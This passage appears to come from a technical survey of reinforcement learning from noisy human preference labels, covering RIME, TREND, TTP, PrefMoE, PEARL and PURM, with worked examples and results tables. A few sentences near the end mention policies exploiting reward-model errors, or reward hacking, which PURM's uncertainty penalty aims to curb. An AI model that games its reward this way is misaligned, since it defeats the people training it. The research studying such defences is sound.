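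| yes | no | yes | 492 ± 188 | 35 ± 24 |
| yes | yes | no | 693 ± 167 | 51 ± 30 |
| yes | yes | yes | 741 ± 139 | 80 ± 28 |

On Walker, the filter alone added 26 points, the warm start alone added 52, and the two together added 310. On Button Press, the filter alone produced most of the gain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, which was 1,000 for Walker and 20,000 for Button Press. A filter has trouble detecting wrong labels when the reward model has been trained on very few labels.

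Without the warm start, RIME scored below adaptive denoising on both tasks (457 against 572, and 65% against 74%). Its dynamic threshold may therefore be no better than dropping a fixed share of high-loss labels when someone knows roughly what share to drop. Giving adaptive denoising the same warm start would settle this.

Dropping labels matters more than reversing them on Walker, where reversal added only 48 points to a method that already had the other two parts. On Button Press it added 29 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. Cheng and colleagues write that reversal always brings some improvement, and it did in seven of their eight comparisons. The exception is Button Press at 10% flips, where adding reversal to the warm start alone lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 89.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

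The RIME paper also tests fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 1.3 in place of the moving one, with 30% of labels flipped. On Button Press, all five fixed thresholds beat PEBBLE with no filter, with success rates from 37% to 65%. On Walker, only one did, scoring 468 against PEBBLE's 431, while the other four scored between 98 and 325. RIME's own threshold settled at 0.97, close to the fixed values of 0.9 and 1.1, so its final value can't explain RIME's score of 741 on Walker. RIME's advantage seems to come from keeping more labels early in training.

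### The number of labels

The main comparison doesn't show how RIME copes with flips alone, because Cheng and colleagues raised the label budget at higher flip rates. In another experiment they held the budget fixed, with five runs per setting:

| Task | Labels | Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| | | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
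| Quadruped | 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| | | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press (%) | 10,000 | RIME | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 |
| | | PEBBLE | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 |
| Hammer (%) | 20,000 | RIME | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| | | PEBBLE | 36.6 | 20.0 | 15.7 |

Flipping 20% of the labels reduced RIME's performance slightly and PEBBLE's substantially. At 30%, RIME's performance fell sharply on Quadruped and Hammer, and on Hammer it scored about two and a half standard errors below PEBBLE. So filtering labels can be worse than not filtering them when there are too few labels for the flip rate.

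RIME benefits more from extra labels than PEBBLE does. With 30% of labels flipped, doubling the label budget raised RIME's success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%, while PEBBLE's rose only from 18% to 22%. In five of six comparisons on Walker, Quadruped and Button Press, RIME also did better than PEBBLE despite having half as many labels. On Hammer, with 30% of labels flipped and 80,000 labels, four times the fixed budget, RIME reached 59% success while PEBBLE stayed at 9%.

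At flip rates above 30%, more labels helped RIME less. Cheng and colleagues ran it on Walker and Cheetah at flip rates from 35% to 50% and judged that it failed at 45% on Walker and at 40% on Cheetah, even with ten times as many labels. On Walker, RIME scored 741 with 1,000 labels at 30% but only 555 with 10,000 labels at 40%, although by Yu's rule four times as many labels should make up for that rise in the flip rate. Yu's rule concerns the strength of the signal in the labels, but RIME also needs a reward model that can tell wrong labels from correct ones, and at a 40% flip rate a larger budget apparently doesn't provide that.

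### When the filter removes the correct labels

When a model's own predictions determine which labels it trains on, its mistakes can become permanent. Suppose the teacher errs 20% of the time on some kind of comparison, and the first few labels happen to be wrong, so the model gives the better segment only a 5% probability of being preferred. With a threshold of 2.35, RIME leaves out every correct label on such a pair, because its loss is 3.0, and trains on every wrong label, because its loss is 0.05. Out of a hundred labels, the model therefore learns only from the twenty or so that are wrong.

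If the model's probability for the better segment falls below 0.1%, RIME also reverses the eighty correct labels, so all hundred labels then favor the worse segment. Scores range from −1 to 1 at each step, and an average difference of only 0.14 per step over a 50-step segment is enough to reach the reversal threshold.

Han and colleagues compare a network that selects its own data to students who mark their own exams and so overlook their own errors. They use a second network to make the selection. RIME instead tries to start with a better model.

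*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves that every correct label has a lower loss than every wrong label naming the same class if the network is accurate enough. The proof covers classification problems in which the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, and it requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones in each class. The network's predictions must also be close to those of an ideal network fitted to unlimited noisy data. With two classes and uniform flips, each prediction must differ from the ideal network's by less than $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$.

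With 10% of labels flipped, the predicted probabilities can thus be wrong by almost 0.4 and still meet the condition. This margin falls to 0.2 at 30% and 0.1 at 40%, while the noisier labels make accurate predictions harder to learn. This fits RIME's abrupt decline between 20% and 30% with a fixed budget. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can still work for many labels when some predictions have larger errors. Gui and colleagues also note that the loss on an example fluctuates during training and recommend averaging it over many passes through the data, whereas RIME uses only the current value.

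The tolerance term partly protects against early mistakes. Its weight is 3 early in training, so a spread of 1 would raise the threshold in the example from 2.35 to 5.35, and RIME would keep the correct labels with a loss of 3.0. The results with fixed thresholds on Walker suggest that this protection is important. But the tolerance term doesn't apply to reversal, whose threshold is fixed.

The warm start is a less direct answer, because it gives the reward model no information about the task. A model trained to predict novelty may score wild flailing above a steady step. Its scores do vary in a somewhat orderly way with the robot's state, however, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes it better at detecting wrong labels than a model with random weights. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, adding the warm start to the filter raised the return from 457 to 741, which supports their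 argument. Some of this gain must come from the agent's smoother start, since the warm start helped a little even without a filter. The two effects are hard to separate because Cheng and colleagues measured the agents' performance but not how many of the dropped labels were wrong.

The warm start reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On Hammer, the full method, which includes the warm start, still fell to 1.8% with 20,000 labels. The warm start also can't help with mistakes the teacher makes consistently, and Li and colleagues found that several kinds of patterned mistakes hurt RIME more than uniformly random flips do.

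### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human labelers. Five students with no knowledge of robotics judged clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their only instruction was that the robot should learn to do backflips. The label budget was 100, in rounds of ten, and each student spent about 20 minutes on the task, mostly waiting for the agents to train.

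For each student, RIME and PEBBLE trained at the same time, and a program mixed their clips before showing them, so the student couldn't tell which algorithm had produced a clip. Each student's labels trained separate agents. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, the only other method in the test.

Nearly 40% of the students' labels were wrong when measured against a reward function that experts had written by hand for the 2017 work. The labels must have been more useful than that error rate suggests. By Yu's rule, 100 labels with 40% uniform flips carry about as much signal as four clean ones, and RIME failed on Cheetah at that rate with 10,000. The result therefore doesn't show that RIME can learn from so few labels with uniform flips at that rate. Perhaps most of the students' errors fell on pairs that hardly differed, or the students judged backflips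 by different criteria from those in the reward function.

The test also doesn't show which part of RIME was responsible, because PEBBLE had neither the warm start nor the filter. With so few labels, the warm start may have mattered more.

### Sending doubtful labels to someone reliable

RIME leaves out the labels that fall between its two thresholds. Later methods use the same thresholds to decide which labels to check. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a vision-language model labels the clips, and a person reviews a random sample of the labels that fall between the thresholds.

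*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, ROVED. A lightweight model compares each image of the robot with a written description of the task, such as "open the door", and labels the clip whose images match it better as preferred. These labels are easy to produce but noisy. ROVED sorts them with RIME's thresholds and settings, and sends up to a quarter of each batch of 128 pairs to a reliable annotator. On eight Meta-World tasks, it matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer reliable labels. Success fell when the researchers chose the annotator's pairs at random and switched the filter off, although this version could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of reliable labels.

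ROVED also begins by training the reward model on 250 labels from the reliable annotator, before any filtering. These labels address early mistakes more directly than RIME's warm start does, because they contain information about the task. However, ROVED's results therefore depend on a supply of clean labels, which RIME doesn't need.

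## Cross-checks among reward models and among annotators

In RIME, the reward model that sorts the labels also trains on the ones it keeps, so an early mistake can lead it to keep more wrong labels. Two later methods add a check from outside that model. TREND has several reward models select labels for one another, while "Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip" records who gave each label and estimates how much to trust each annotator.

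### Three reward models in a cycle

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, kept PEBBLE's three reward models but changed which labels each one trains on. For every batch of labels:

1. Each model computes its loss on every label and picks the 60% with the lowest loss. This is the small-loss rule that RIME also uses.
2. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 passes its own to model 3, and model 3 passes its own to model 1.
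3. Each model trains only on the selection it receives.

Suppose a few wrong labels early on have caused model 1 to score the worse of two kinds of behaviour higher. Model 1 now trains on data selected by model 3. If model 3 ranks the two kinds correctly, model 1 receives mostly correct labels and can recover. But model 2 trains on model 1's bad selection, so the mistake can spread before it is corrected.

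The idea comes from Co-teaching, in which two image classifiers select data for each other. Han and colleagues argue that the receiving network weakens an error passed to it, because it has already learned the simple patterns in the correct labels. On images of handwritten digits, they compared Co-teaching with a single network that selects its own low-loss examples. With 45% of labels changed to one particular wrong digit, the single network classified 80.9% of test images correctly and Co-teaching 87.6%. With half the labels changed to random digits, the scores were 90.1% and 91.3%, so most of the benefit in that case came from selecting data rather than from the cross-check.

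### Errors that all three models share

Cross-checking helps only while the models make different mistakes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) found in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the two networks in Co-teaching grow more alike as training continues. Once they agree, each network receives the examples it would have picked for itself, and the cross-check stops working. They therefore train only on examples that the two networks classify differently.

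TREND has no such rule. It starts the models from different weights and trains them on the labels in different orders. It also queries the teacher about pairs on which the models disagree, which may keep the models different for longer, but they all train on the same pool of labels.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* has a formula for how much such overlap costs when an ensemble averages its scores. If the errors of $J$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is worth

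$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Three models are worth 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5, and barely more than one at 0.9. TREND's models exchange selections as well as averaging scores, so the formula doesn't measure the value of the cycle itself. But models with highly correlated errors will also tend to select the same wrong labels.

Consistent mistakes by the teacher produce this kind of correlation. All three models can learn the same wrong preference order, and each then passes the wrong labels to the others because those labels fit its predictions best. The models can also share errors about behaviour that no label covers, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with language reward models.

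### What the demonstrations do

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly. It uses them in two places when training the policy.

Before any labels arrive, the policy learns to imitate the expert's actions instead of exploring unfamiliar states as in PEBBLE. During the main training, every batch mixes demonstration steps with the agent's own experience. The demonstrations' share falls from 50% to 25% over the first 50,000 steps. The policy trains on its own experience with SAC and the learned reward as usual. It also minimises the squared difference between its action and the expert's on demonstration steps, with a weight of 4 on this term.

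The imitation term doesn't depend on the reward model, so it keeps moving the policy towards correct behaviour even when the learned reward is wrong. The reward models never train directly on the demonstrations, but they may still benefit from them, because an agent that starts near success produces clips worth comparing.

### TREND's results

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three Meta-World tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped uniformly, and ran each setting five times. They used one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. At 40% flips, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. When PEBBLE and RIME used the same demonstrations in the same way, TREND still led by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. Imitating the expert without reinforcement learning also did worse than TREND.

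An experiment on Button Press with 40% of labels flipped separates the effect of the cross-checking cycle from that of demonstrations. PEBBLE alone failed completely. Adding the cycle raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration as well raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE with the demonstration but without the cycle did poorly, though it did not fail completely. The 90% result thus depends on clean demonstrations as well as on cross-checking, as Li and colleagues also point out. This limits where TREND applies, since people often turn to preference labels because nobody can demonstrate the task. For example, the students who taught a simulated robot to do backflips could recognise a good backflip, but they would have had trouble steering the robot through one.

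On Hammer at 40% flips, Huang and colleagues also had each model train on the labels it selected instead of passing them to the next model in the cycle. Self-selection did better than PEBBLE but worse than the cycle. This single setting is the only direct comparison of the two.

They also counted the wrong labels in the training data, which Cheng and colleagues did not do for RIME. On Hammer with 40% flips, about 80% of the labels that TREND trained on were correct. Out of every 100 labels, 60 are correct before filtering. TREND keeps 60 labels, of which about 48 are correct and 12 wrong, so it drops 28 of the 40 wrong labels and 12 of the 60 correct ones. Yu's rule for uniform flips implies that 60 labels with a 20% flip rate carry about five times as much signal as 100 labels with a 40% flip rate. The real gain is probably smaller, because the remaining wrong labels are the ones that already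 fit the models' mistakes.

TREND's selection rate of 60% equals the share of correct labels when 40% are flipped, so TREND uses some information about the flip rate that RIME doesn't have. When only 20% are flipped, selecting 60% discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues found that selection rates between 50% and 65% all worked reasonably well at 40% flips, though performance could fall if the selection rate was too high or too low.

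In a final test on Drawer Open, a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, labelled pairs of images and was wrong 36.4% of the time. An existing method that trains on such labels without filtering succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. A vision-language model is likely to misread similar images in similar ways, so its errors are presumably less uniform than random flips. This makes the result encouraging, though it comes from one task. On Hammer and Button Press, the error rate rose as high as 50%, and TREND performed as poorly as the unfiltered method.

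### A trust value for each annotator

TREND and RIME evaluate each label separately, without using the annotator's identity. If one of four annotators misread the instructions and always picks the worse clip, a quarter of all labels are wrong. By Yu's rule, 100 labels with 25% uniform flips are as useful as 25 clean ones. But someone who knows which annotator made the errors can reverse that annotator's labels and use all 100.

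Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method on this idea, called TTP, which adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. If $d = R(A) - R(B)$ is the difference in total reward, annotator $k$ prefers $A$ with probability

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k d}}.$$

The trust value $\alpha_k$ is positive for an annotator who tends to choose the better clip, zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who tends to choose the worse clip. The program needs only a record of which annotator gave each label, and nobody has to label the same pair twice.

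TTP learns the reward model and the trust values together, by minimising the usual cross-entropy summed over all annotators' labels. For one label $y$, the two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = \alpha_k\,(P_k - y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = d\,(P_k - y).$$

In the first, a negative $\alpha_k$ makes the label move the reward in the opposite direction. In the second, trust rises when the annotator's choices agree with the current reward and falls when they oppose it. Random choices push trust back towards zero on average.

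Hosseini and colleagues made three changes to keep the training stable:

- TTP applies a tanh function to every trust value and divides by the largest magnitude, so that the most trusted annotator always has a trust of 1 or −1. Without this step, the reward could double while all the trust values halved, and the predictions would stay the same.
- It gives each label an extra weight proportional to the size of the annotator's trust. An annotator with half the trust of another then moves the reward about a quarter as much.
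- It holds the trust values fixed when it computes the update to the reward, and the reward fixed when it computes the update to the trust values, so that the extra weights don't distort the trust.

The extra weight matters most when some annotators answer at random. On Walker, with two reliable annotators, two random and one reversed, returns levelled off around 550 without the extra weight and reached about 950 with it.

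### One reliable, one random and one reversed annotator

Suppose a reliable annotator, a random one and a reversed one each label the same kind of pair many times, and clip $A$ is better by a reward of 2. The reliable annotator, with a trust of 1, chooses $A$ 88% of the time, the random one 50% and the reversed one 12%. The pooled labels favour $A$ exactly half the time, so an ordinary reward model trained on them assigns the two clips equal reward.

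The record of who gave which label contains much more information, but two explanations fit it equally well:

| Annotator | Share of labels for $A$ | Trust if $A$ is better by 2 | Trust if $B$ is better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 88% | 1 | −1 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 12% | −1 | 1 |

The predictions depend only on the product $\alpha_k d$, which stays the same when both factors change sign. Neither collecting more labels nor testing the model on held-out labels from the same annotators can show which explanation is correct. Yet an agent trained on the second explanation would try to do the opposite of the task.

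With a second reliable annotator, the pooled labels favour $A$ 59.5% of the time. If all four annotators start with equal trust, the reward model first learns a difference of about 0.39 in favour of $A$ and predicts that each annotator will choose $A$ 59.5% of the time. Both reliable annotators choose $A$ more often than that, so their trust rises. The random annotator chooses $A$ slightly less often and the reversed one much less often, so their trust falls. The derivative of the loss with respect to trust is −0.11 for each reliable annotator, 0.04 for the random one and 0.18 for the reversed one. The reversed annotator's trust therefore falls fastest and eventually becomes negative, after which that annotator's labels also push the reward in the correct direction.

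TTP therefore breaks the tie by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. This works only because TTP starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that scores every clip zero, so the first update follows the majority. Hosseini and colleagues always gave the annotators equal numbers of labels, but by the same arithmetic one prolific annotator could outvote the others. If two reliable annotators gave 100 labels each on this pair and a reversed one gave 300, only 42% of the labels would favour $A$, and the first update would move the reward in the wrong direction.

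This ambiguity is older than preference-based robot training. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that reversing every worker's reliability leaves the distribution of their answers unchanged, and it rules out the reversed solution by assuming that the average reliability is positive. It also requires at least three workers who don't answer at random. The three-annotator example fails both conditions because only two of its annotators are informative and their average reliability is zero.

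Forbidding negative trust is a weaker remedy. TTP could then only ignore reversed annotators, and in the example it would still have to choose between trusting the reliable annotator and the reversed one. A few comparisons known to be correct would determine the sign directly. Comparing one of TREND's demonstrations with a clip of aimless movement might provide one. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of such external reference data to future work.

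### What the theorem guarantees

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the reversal is the only ambiguity that matters if two conditions hold. Chains of compared pairs must connect all the clips, and chains of shared pairs whose clips differ in reward must connect all the annotators with nonzero trust.

The proof starts from two sets of rewards and trust values that give the same label probabilities. For each annotator, all reward differences in one set must be a fixed multiple of those in the other. Two annotators who label the same pair must have the same multiple, because they are judging the same difference. The chains extend this multiple, $a$, to all annotators, which gives $R' = aR + b$ and $\alpha_k' = \alpha_k / a$. Fixing the largest trust at 1 or −1 leaves only $a = 1$ or $a = -1$. The constant $b$ has no effect because comparisons depend only on reward differences.

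The theorem assumes that the label probabilities are known exactly, and it doesn't show that training finds the right solution. It also doesn't cover the method's main experiments, in which no two annotators label the same pair. In principle, the learned reward could then have the correct sign on one annotator's clips and the opposite sign on another's. The shared reward model makes this unlikely because it tends to give similar scores to similar clips, but that is an observation about training, not part of the proof.

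### Experiments with unreliable annotators

The first experiments used artificial clips with a known reward and no agent. Each simulated annotator labelled 256 pairs. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward had the correct sign, measured by a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward:

| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
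| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero makes TTP follow the majority, whether or not the majority is right. (Small random starting values, of about the size a standard network would produce, also gave the correct sign in at least 92% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones.)

Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, random and reversed annotators. TTP found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, did little better than chance when the two were equal in number, and failed when there were more reversed annotators. Random annotators hardly affected the result, so the reliable ones didn't need to be a majority of the whole group.

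The tests with learning agents used PEBBLE with TTP added and four simulated annotators, with ten runs per setting. With one reversed annotator, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time on Sweep Into, and RIME about half as often. PEBBLE alone and MCP, another method for corrupted labels, stayed near zero. On Cheetah, TTP's return was about 800, while none of the others exceeded 570. The gaps narrowed when a random annotator replaced the reversed one, as Yu's rule predicts. One random annotator in four makes 12.5% of the pooled labels wrong, so 100 pooled labels are about as informative as 56 clean ones. Ignoring that annotator increases this only to 75.

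A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one, because TTP can invert the reversed labels. On Walker with 500 labels, replacing one of three random annotators with a reversed one raised the return from 263 to 533. However, the average gain over four such comparisons was only 98, and the difference disappeared by 3,000 labels.

These tests suit TTP particularly well because each simulated annotator has one fixed tendency and the rival methods don't use the annotators' identities. TTP would also miss a mistake that all annotators make on the same kind of pair, since they would agree with one another and all keep high trust.

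The gains are smaller with real crowds. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the same model of annotators to rank fixed lists of items, as *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) had done. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces looked older. Estimating each worker's reliability raised ranking accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The organisers had already removed workers who failed test questions, which left few bad labels to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The gains became large when Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or reversed their answers.

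### PrefMoE: several patterns of preference

TTP assumes that there is one correct reward and that annotators differ only in how accurately they report it. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the concern that annotators judge by different criteria, and that a single reward model averages these into a reward that matches no annotator's preferences.

PrefMoE's reward model has four scoring parts, which the paper calls experts, though they are parts of a network and not people. A further network, the router, reads the whole clip and decides how much weight each part gets. If $g_k(A)$ is the weight of part $k$ and $R_k(A)$ is its score for clip $A$, the total is

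$$R(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(A)\,R_k(A), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(A) = 1.$$

An additional term in the loss penalises uneven use of the four parts. Without it, the router soon sent everything to one of them.

Yuan and colleagues trained on real labels, from 100 crowd workers for locomotion and maze tasks and from 10 annotators for robot-arm tasks. The agents then learned from recorded behaviour, with five runs per task:

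| Tasks | Step-by-step model | Same, with RIME's filter | Whole-clip model, one part | PrefMoE, four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (score) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (score) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (success, %) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The largest gains came from scoring whole clips instead of single steps. PrefMoE's own contribution, using four parts instead of one, added about seven points on locomotion and almost nothing on the robot arm. On one robot-arm task, opening a door, PrefMoE did worse, with 74.7% against 80.8%.

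Another test suggests that the number of annotators matters, though a larger network might explain part of the gain. Yuan and colleagues kept the number of labelled pairs fixed and varied how many people supplied the labels. With ten annotators, the single-part model did about as well as the four-part PrefMoE. As the number rose to 100, the single-part model got worse while PrefMoE stayed level.

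It's less clear that PrefMoE models different people's values. Its router takes the clip as input but not the annotator's identity, so each clip gets one score regardless of the annotator. PrefMoE can apply different criteria to different kinds of clip, but if half the annotators prefer a fast run and the other half a steady one, it can only predict a 50% preference for each, as a single model would.

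PrefMoE was also more robust than the single-part model to labels that Yuan and colleagues flipped at random. Its locomotion score fell by 3.4 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped, compared with 6.8 for the single-part model and 2.5 for RIME's filter. Random flips don't reflect anyone's values, so some of PrefMoE's advantage with 100 annotators could come from resistance to ordinary mistakes. The final scores measure performance on one fixed task, so they don't show whether any annotator got the behaviour they preferred.

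### Mistakes and differences in values

A label is a mistake if it contradicts the annotator's own criteria, for example because they pressed the wrong key or missed a fall at the end of a clip. It reflects a difference in values if the annotator saw both clips properly but wants something different from the robot than other annotators do. Mistakes and differences in values can produce identical labels, but they call for opposite treatment.

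Suppose three annotators want a robot to move fast and a fourth wants it to move gently, and in most pairs the faster clip is also the rougher one. The fourth annotator then disagrees with the others on most pairs, so TTP gives them negative trust and counts their votes for gentleness as votes for speed. This pushes the robot away from what they asked for, which does more harm than ignoring their labels. Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust is appropriate only when annotators share an underlying objective, and that reversing a dissenter's labels could override valid preferences.

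Showing annotators some pairs twice would help separate the two cases, because someone who errs at random will sometimes contradict their own earlier answer. If an annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time, independent slips at a rate of about 2.6% would explain the other 5%. If that annotator also disagrees with everyone else on 40% of pairs, slips at that rate can't be the reason. They may have different values, or they may have misunderstood the instructions. Asking the annotator might show which, but the labels can't.

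Whether the majority is a reasonable guide also depends on the task. Whether a drawer is open has one right answer, so the majority is usually worth following. How a robot should move around people is partly a matter of taste, as are many questions people ask chatbots. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability from conflicting labels on language-model answers and notes that conflicts are especially common on controversial or subjective topics. On such topics, a low reliability score may mean only that the annotator holds a minority view. Training separate reward models for groups of like-minded users, as in the simulation with 30 users by Kim, Lee and colleagues, avoids overruling the minority but leaves each model with fewer labels to learn from.

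## Reward models that output a mean and a variance

A reward model can represent uncertainty about each behaviour or answer, rather than about annotators as TTP does, by predicting a range of plausible rewards. This range is usually a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a variance. The mean serves as the score, and the variance is supposed to be large where the labels don't support a confident score. A single network predicts both numbers, while PEBBLE's ensemble gets a similar spread from three networks.

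### PEARL: adding noise to the rewards

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) copies preference labels from another task, so its reward model has to learn from noisy labels. The method matches clips of one task, such as pressing a button, with clips of another, such as opening a drawer, and carries the preferences over. Between 63% and 87% of the copied labels agreed with the true reward.

For each step $t$ of a clip, the network predicts a mean $\hat r_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$. During training, the program draws noisy rewards $\beta_t = \hat r_t + \sigma_t\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is standard normal noise, and puts them into the Bradley–Terry formula as if they were ordinary scores. The loss combines the cross-entropy (CE) on the means with the average cross-entropy over five such draws:

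$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\hat r) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\mathrm{CE}(\beta)\big].$$

Suppose the means give the better clip a 95% chance of winning, and $\sigma_t$ is 0.2 at each of 50 steps. If the draws are independent, the noise in the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 2, and the predicted chance averages 87% over the draws. In the second term, a reversed label then pulls with strength 0.87 instead of 0.95, and a correct one with 0.13 instead of 0.05. About six and a half correct labels then balance one reversed label, compared with nineteen without the noise. But the first term ignores the variance, and $\lambda$ was 0.1 in nearly all the experiments, so for the whole loss the number of correct labels needed only falls from 19 to about 16.

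The noise also raises the average loss, so the network would otherwise learn to shrink the variance to zero. Liu and colleagues prevent this with a third term that penalises low variance. The balance between these terms doesn't make the variance a good measure of conflicting labels. For a given gap between the means, noise raises the loss by the same amount whichever clip the label favours. The increase is largest when the two clips have similar scores. Conflicting labels bring the scores together, so if anything they encourage a smaller variance. PEARL's variance seems to act more as noise that discourages memorisation than as a record of doubtful labels.

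Liu and colleagues compared their Gaussian reward model with Preference Transformer, the scalar reward model on which they built it, in ten combinations of source and target task with five runs each. With copied labels, the average success rate was 71.2% for the scalar model and 78.1% for the Gaussian one, while the scalar model with error-free labels reached 83.8%. The Gaussian model did better in all ten combinations, although nearly half the average gain came from closing a door, where results varied widely between runs. In a separate test on three tasks with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, its advantage was clearest at the higher rates. The Gaussian model also replaced the layer that Preference Transformer uses to weight the steps of a clip, so the variance may not account for all of the improvement.

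### PURM: a variance that responds to the label

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, applied a similar idea to language models, with one important difference in the loss. Their model, PURM, gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It averages the Bradley–Terry probability over every reward the two answers might have:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\;\mathcal N\!\left(z;\ \mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2\right)dz.$$

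Here $z$ is the difference between the two rewards, and $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density with the mean and variance shown. The integral has no convenient closed form, so the program estimates it from random draws of $z$. The loss is $-\log P$ for the recorded choice. PEARL averages the losses of the draws. PURM averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a contradictory label can increase the variance.

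Take the same example, with a 95% chance from the means alone and a standard deviation of 2 for the difference:

| Label | Probability without variance | Probability with variance | Loss without variance | Loss with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the means | 95% | 87% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Contradicts the means | 5% | 13% | 3.00 | 2.01 |

A smaller variance lowers the loss when the label agrees with the means, and a larger variance lowers it when the label contradicts them. The larger variance also reduces the contradictory label's pull on the difference between the means from 0.95 to 0.60, because the variance now accounts for part of the disagreement.

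Sun and colleagues describe this as the model becoming more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the label, so once the network has memorised a wrong label, the loss shrinks the variance on that pair too.

PURM ranked answers slightly better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model and four public preference datasets, PURM scored 84.2% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and the Bradley–Terry model scored 82.9%. An average of five ordinary models scored 84.8%.

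### Uncertainty as overlap

PURM doesn't use the standard deviation directly as its measure of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues argue that a wide distribution can still be certain if it lies far from all the others, because the model would hardly ever confuse that answer with another. They measure the overlap of two distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

$$BC = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{4(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}\right).$$

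The overlap between two answers' reward distributions equals 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means are 2 apart, the overlap is 0.61. If both standard deviations are 2 and the means are still 2 apart, it is 0.88. An answer's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with many other answers.

This measure depends on how unusual a score is as well as how reliable it is. Suppose all the other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer with the same distribution has the maximum uncertainty of 1. If its mean is instead 4 or −4, its uncertainty is only 0.14. Low uncertainty for unusually high scores is worrying in a method designed to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors, because such exploitation tends to produce those scores.

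### Adding uncertainty or subtracting it

When PURM trains a language model, the reward for an answer is

$$r^* = \mu - \lambda u.$$

RUNE adds uncertainty to the reward to attract the agent to unfamiliar behaviour. PURM subtracts it to keep the policy among answers that the reward model can score with confidence. The sign can change which of two answers wins, as in this example with a weight of 0.5:

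| Answer | Mean | Uncertainty | With a bonus | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

With a bonus, the policy learns to produce B. With a penalty, it learns to produce A, even though B has the higher mean.

The right choice depends mainly on whether anyone will label the new behaviour. In RUNE, the teacher may soon compare a clip of B with something else and so correct its score. In PURM's experiments, the reward model is fixed before the policy starts training. If B's true reward is only 1.0, no later label will correct the estimate, and a policy that favours B would continue to do so. The penalty also has a drawback, because the policy gives up the better answer if B's true reward is 3.0.

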